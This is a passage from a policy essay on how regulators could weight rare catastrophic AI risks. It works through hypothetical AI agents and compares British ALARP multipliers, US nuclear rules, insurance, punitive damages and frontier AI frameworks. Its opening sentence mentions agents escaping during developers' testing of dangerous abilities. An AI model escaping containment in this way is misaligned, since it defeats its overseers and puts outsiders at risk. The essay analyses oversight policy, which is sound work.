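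The agents escaped while their developers were testing them, so the oversight itself put outsiders at risk. The burden of testing a dangerous ability should include the chance of an escape, along with the money and the delay. A rule that required more of these tests without secure places to run them could increase the tail risk it was meant to reduce.

### Which of the critics' premises stand

The critics are right that people often use a best guess where they need an average, and that this matters far more for the water agent than for the claims agent. They are also right that reviewing one deployment at a time misses the value of precautions that many deployments share. Both are mistakes in applying the test, and neither requires abandoning the comparison of burden with expected loss.

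The premise about limited assets holds for firms that decide for themselves and whose only deterrent is a lawsuit. It applies to regulators only to the extent that they rely on those firms for information. Burbank's warning about absent parties and uncounted benefits is plausible, but no one has measured it directly in AI oversight. The evidence on compliance costs is mixed. The dismal theorem does not apply to any deployment whose worst case has a known limit.

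Probability neglect can push decisions in either direction, so it does not refute the critics. But some rare risks already receive too much weight, so adding weight to all of them would be a poor correction. The critics' case is strongest for systems that have run for years without incident, because several of the errors can occur together there and multiply. A utility that used its best guess and counted only its own $100 million loss would put the water agent's expected loss at $10,000 a month. An analyst who used the average and counted everyone's losses would put it at $2.18 million, 218 times as much.

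## Rules that give rare catastrophes more weight

British safety law deliberately weights the comparison of burden and benefit in favour of safety. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test comes from the Court of Appeal's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and has a defence only if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

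SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a compensation claim that predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. But the regulator applies the same test to the Act's phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists call the standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

### How much disproportion is gross

A draft checklist of the regulator's views, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), turns the test into a formula. A firm may refuse a measure if

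cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

With a factor of 1, this is an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, has no fixed method for choosing the factor and no authoritative guidance from the courts. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

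The choice of factor matters for both the water agent and the claims agent.

| Precaution | Extra cost per month | Extra losses prevented | Cost ÷ benefit | Required at a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulator for the water agent | $50,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 | 1, 3 and 10 |
| Upgrade to the elaborate simulator | $50,000 | $20,000 | 2.5 | 3 and 10 |
| Human review of the less risky 80% of claims | $160,000 | $36,000 | 4.4 | 10 only |

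At a factor of 10, the most the utility could be required to spend to remove the whole risk rises from $200,000 to $2 million a month. The benefits office would have to review every claim, which would be poor value because its errors are frequent, well measured and mostly correctable. HSE avoids most of this waste by allowing a higher factor only where the risk is higher.

A multiplier roughly corrects for several errors at once. If the utility's engineers used their best guess of the failure rate instead of the average, a factor of 10 nearly corrects the error, because their average was 11 times the best guess. But if they already used the average, the same factor raises the spending limit from $2.18 million to $21.8 million a month and counts the same uncertainty twice. A regulator should find out which corrections an estimate already includes before multiplying it.

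The public pays for this caution. If a rule gives catastrophic losses 10 times their normal weight, a utility may have to spend $10 to prevent $1 of expected loss, and it can't spend that money on replacing lead pipes.

British inspectors start with established good practice rather than the multiplier. HSE expects firms to follow that practice and doesn't let them use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine it. AI oversight has much less established practice, so decisions about it would have to rely more on a multiplier.

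### Reading the EU's AI Act this way

In the 2026 article *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann proposes interpreting the Act through ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Banned practices would count as intolerable risks and minimal-risk systems as broadly acceptable ones. Providers of high-risk systems, which fall in between, would have to reduce risk "until further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits".

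The Act doesn't contain that test. Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" and requires providers to design risks out as far as is technically feasible. Neither requirement refers to cost. Teichmann's reading would therefore be more lenient than a literal one in some cases, though stricter than ordinary balancing of costs and benefits. It would also need a figure for how far a safeguard's cost must exceed its benefit before a provider may leave it out. The water agent's provider would have to pay for the elaborate simulator at a factor of 3 but not at a factor of 2, and Teichmann doesn't choose between them. Teichmann's support for the ALARP test is a paper about investment risk, which is a weak basis for interpreting a safety law.

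### Limits that don't depend on cost

A floor is a minimum requirement that applies whatever the result of the cost comparison. Britain sets one as an upper limit on risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an imposed risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public. For accidents that could kill 50 or more people, such as an explosion at a chemical plant beside a housing estate, it proposes a limit of one such accident in 5,000 years.

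The water agent would break that limit if its disaster killed 50 people, because it causes one such disaster about every 830 years. The elaborate simulator would lengthen that interval only to about 2,100 years, which is still too short. A pump that blocked nine in ten fatal doses would lengthen it to about 8,300 years, and the utility could then use the agent. But if 1,000 utilities used the agent with the same pump, one of them would still poison a city about every eight years. A limit on each site can therefore allow a national total that few people would accept.

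American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, but doesn't define that level with a number. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on "backfitting", or changes to plants it had already licensed, that would have let it consider costs when deciding what counted as adequate. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It held that the NRC must set and enforce the adequate level regardless of cost, and may consider costs only for improvements beyond that level.

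The current version, eCFR's *Backfitting*, follows that division:

- If a change is necessary for adequate protection, the Commission must always require it.
- If there are several ways to reach adequate protection and the Commission has to prescribe one, it may consider cost in choosing.
- Beyond adequate protection, a change must bring a "substantial increase" in safety that justifies its cost.

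This stops a plant's owner from arguing that basic safety is too expensive. It also avoids applying a weighted comparison of costs and benefits to minor improvements, as a pure multiplier would. Its weakness is that officials still have to decide how much risk to allow, because the court accepted that "adequate" protection is not absolute protection. An official who thinks a measure is too expensive can call the plant adequate without it.

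A floor's value also depends on how well compliance can be verified. The utility could never show from its record that the agent causes fewer than one disaster in 5,000 years, but an inspector could check in an afternoon whether a pump is physically able to deliver a fatal dose. For AI deployments with rare failures, a floor that requires a specific safeguard will usually be easier to enforce than one that limits the probability of disaster.

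### Whether the extra weight has a stopping point

One objection to giving safety extra weight is that there is always another precaution to take. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now makes this objection to one of its own rules. For about 50 years, American nuclear plants and hospitals have had to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA but keeping the limits for workers and the public. It argued that people had come to interpret ALARA as requiring ever lower doses "without a reasonable stopping point", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Under the proposal, specific duties would apply as doses reach set levels.

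The Commission estimates that the package would save about $10.5 million a year, most of it for the industry. American agencies often value preventing a death at $10 million or more, so about one extra death a year would cancel the savings. The package would also raise the limit on radioactive releases into the environment, which by the Commission's figures would increase the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 4 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 for someone exposed at the limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the Commission expected its remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses low.

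ALARA did have a formal stopping point. When the Commission rejected earlier petitions against it, it explained that licensees had to take reasonable measures but didn't have to reach an absolute minimum. The problem was that "reasonable" had no number attached. A published multiplier supplies that number. At a factor of 10, the utility may refuse any precaution that costs more than ten times the losses it prevents. HSE's reluctance to fix its factors keeps its judgment flexible, but a regulator that wants firms to know when they can stop adding precautions should publish its factors.

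### Cautious estimates

A regulator can also keep the same comparison but change the probability used in it. HSE expects firms to test how much their results change under different assumptions, especially when they want to show that a measure isn't worthwhile. A stricter rule would replace the best guess with a figure that the analyst is 95% sure the true rate doesn't exceed.

This rule can give strange results when the danger lies in one unlikely possibility. The engineers estimated a 10% chance that the water agent's failure rate is one in a million.

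| Chance that the rate is one in a million | Best guess | Average | 95% upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 | $2.18 million | $20 million |
| 4% | $200,000 | $992,000 | $200,000 |

*Expected loss per month.*

The "cautious" figure falls a hundredfold when the chance drops from 10% to 4%, which puts it below the average. The average has no such jump, and it is the right figure for an expected loss. Regulators would do better to require the average and have firms publish the range behind it, so that others can see which assumption most affects the result.

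A cautious default can still help when a provider has done no analysis. If the regulator assumes a rate of one in a million until someone shows otherwise, the provider has a reason to find out the actual rate. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, departments that don't know an answer choose the lowest score.

### Who has to prove it

In Britain, the firm has to prove that a measure was not reasonably practicable, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990). The court then weighs how likely the danger was against the cost of removing it. Under the American backfit rule, the regulator has to produce a documented analysis before it can require anything beyond adequate protection.

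Suppose nobody knows whether the $50,000 upgrade to the simulator would prevent $20,000 or $200,000 in losses a month. Under the British arrangement, the utility has to buy the upgrade or produce evidence against it, whereas the American one lets the utility wait for the regulator to produce evidence, much of which the utility or its provider holds. The British arrangement therefore suits AI better, at least where the firm controls the records and the system.

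The burden of proof should apply to a particular measure. A utility can show what an upgrade costs and how it performed in trials. Requiring proof that an agent will never cause a disaster would amount to a ban, because no one can provide it.

### Making the firm face the whole loss

A utility with $100 million in assets ignores most of the cost of a $2 billion disaster because it could never pay that much. Compulsory insurance addresses this. If the law required $2 billion of cover, the premium would be at least $200,000 a month. If the insurer took $100,000 off the premium for renting the basic simulator, the discount would more than cover the $50,000 rent.

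But the insurer has to know that the simulator halves the risk, and it has as few disasters to learn from as the engineers do. If it shares their doubts, it will charge at least $2.18 million a month, and the utility will give up an agent that saves it only $300,000. That may be the right result. But if a faulty update poisoned 1,000 cities at once, the claims would come to $2 trillion, which no insurance market could pay.

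The United States has required nuclear operators to carry a form of insurance since 1957. Each operator must buy private cover, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that cover, all operators contribute to a common fund. The law also caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion, so victims or taxpayers would bear any further losses.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to charge companies for AI disasters that nobody could insure. He argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe through these smaller cases, before it happens.

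Suppose the water agent causes 100 small accidents, each costing $1 million, for every $2 billion disaster. The utility could pay only $100 million after a disaster, which leaves $1.9 billion unpaid. A court would therefore add

$1.9 billion ÷ 100 = $19 million

to the damages for each small accident. The utility would face such a bill about once every eight years, and its expected payments would equal the harm it causes.

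The proposal is hard to apply because the right addition depends on the assumption of 100 small accidents for each disaster. If there were 1,000, the addition would be $1.9 million, and if there were ten, it would be $190 million, more than the utility owns. A court would have to estimate this number from the same thin evidence that regulators struggle with, and would do so just after an accident, when people tend to over-react. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they would be 19 times. The proposal doesn't work at all for a danger that causes no smaller accidents first.

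Weil's approach has a clear advantage over a list of required tests because the company chooses how to reduce the risk and has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. The approach seems more useful as an addition to floors than as a replacement for them.

### One assessment for many deployments

A single assessment of a shared model corrects the mistake of considering each user separately. If one simulator could serve all 1,000 utilities, the $50,000 upgrade would prevent $20 million in losses a month and would be justified without a multiplier.

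Nuclear regulators already work partly like this. The backfit rule refers to standard reactor designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certifies each design once, and companies can then cite it when they apply for licences for particular plants. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also apply to the model, whatever its users do with it.

The calculation requires knowing how many deployments there are. A provider that sells access can count its customers, but nobody can count the copies of a model that anyone may download. A fault missed by a single shared assessment could harm a thousand cities instead of the one it would have harmed under separate reviews, so the shared assessment should be more thorough than any of the reviews it replaces.

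### What frontier AI rules require

None of the main rules for frontier AI uses a multiplier. Most require risk to be acceptable and let the developer decide what counts as acceptable.

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to setting a floor. Providers that sign the code must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance. They may proceed with a model only if its risks are "determined to be acceptable", and they must include a "safety margin" for the limits of their tests and safeguards. The code therefore combines a cautious estimate with a limit, applied once to a model for all its uses. But each provider proposes its own criteria, and the code does not specify the size of the margin. Under the code, scrutiny should also be proportionate to the risk.

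The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These duties can reveal how a developer treats tail risks, but they don't make the developer give those risks more weight.

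The developers' own frameworks are looser still. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, all meant to keep severe risks "at an acceptable level". According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision.

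Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such limits can loosen over time. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one before it, the tenth can carry 2.6 times the original risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules on November 30, 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause and accepts that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". The proposal has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

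- a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or starts to use one internally
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators inside each company with "roughly employee-like access"
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors
- legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

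Under Amodei's proposal, the government could use a defined administrative process to block a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". This would be a floor, like the code's, but the government would apply it instead of the developer. But Amodei's phrase is no more precise than "adequate protection", and the proposal would need a standard defining it before a company could predict a decision or a court could review one.

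*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days. The value of the longer wait would depend largely on what the evaluators could learn in that time. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed that developers prove their safeguards before their systems cross each new capability threshold. This would put the burden of proof on the companies that hold the evidence.

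### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related doubt about Amodei's first essay in September, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

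The motive is a good reason to examine the details, but we can't judge from it whether a rule is justified. Giving evaluators employee-like access burdens a company of 50 people proportionately far more than a company of 5,000. The waiting period might instead burden the leading companies more, since it would apply to models with much greater capabilities, which those companies are most likely to produce.

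Sacks's point about small models is much stronger against fixed duties than against a multiplier, because ten times a trivial expected loss is still trivial. Even under a factor of 10, a custom model that sorts invoices would require almost no oversight. Some small models deserve more attention, as VandeHei and Allen note, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. A rule based on possible harm would cover such models, but thresholds based on a developer's size, like those in SB 53, would miss them.

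A regulator could also pace the industry according to each company's level of risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says this would reward companies for adopting safer but less efficient methods. It also warns that risk assessment is subjective, which makes such a scheme "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence". Multipliers and cautious estimates have the same problem. Incumbents can gain from the regulator's discretion as easily as from fixed costs, because they can afford to argue for longer. Publishing the factors and reasons would reduce that advantage.

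### When caution blocks something safer

Giving extra weight to the risks of a new system can leave people with a more dangerous old system. Suppose again that the agent saves the utility $300,000 a month and that the engineers it replaces would cause disasters twice as often. A regulator using a factor of 10 requires a safeguard that costs $350,000 a month and prevents $100,000 in losses. The utility would lose $50,000 a month by keeping the agent, so it goes back to the engineers. The expected loss doubles from $200,000 to $400,000.

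The multiplier should apply to both risks, so if $1 of expected loss from the agent counts as $10, $1 of expected loss from the engineers should too. The safeguard would then be worth $1 million a month if the utility keeps the agent, but requiring it would do $2 million of harm a month if the utility drops the agent. A subsidy of a little over $50,000 a month would keep the agent running with the safeguard in place, and would be cheap at either weight.

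These figures use the best guess of the agent's failure rate. With the average, the engineers would be the safer choice.

Floors can also block the safer option. At twice the agent's rate, the engineers would cause a disaster about once in 420 years, which is even further from HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years. A limit that applied only to AI would remove the agent and leave the engineers in place. The limit should apply to whoever or whatever runs the waterworks.
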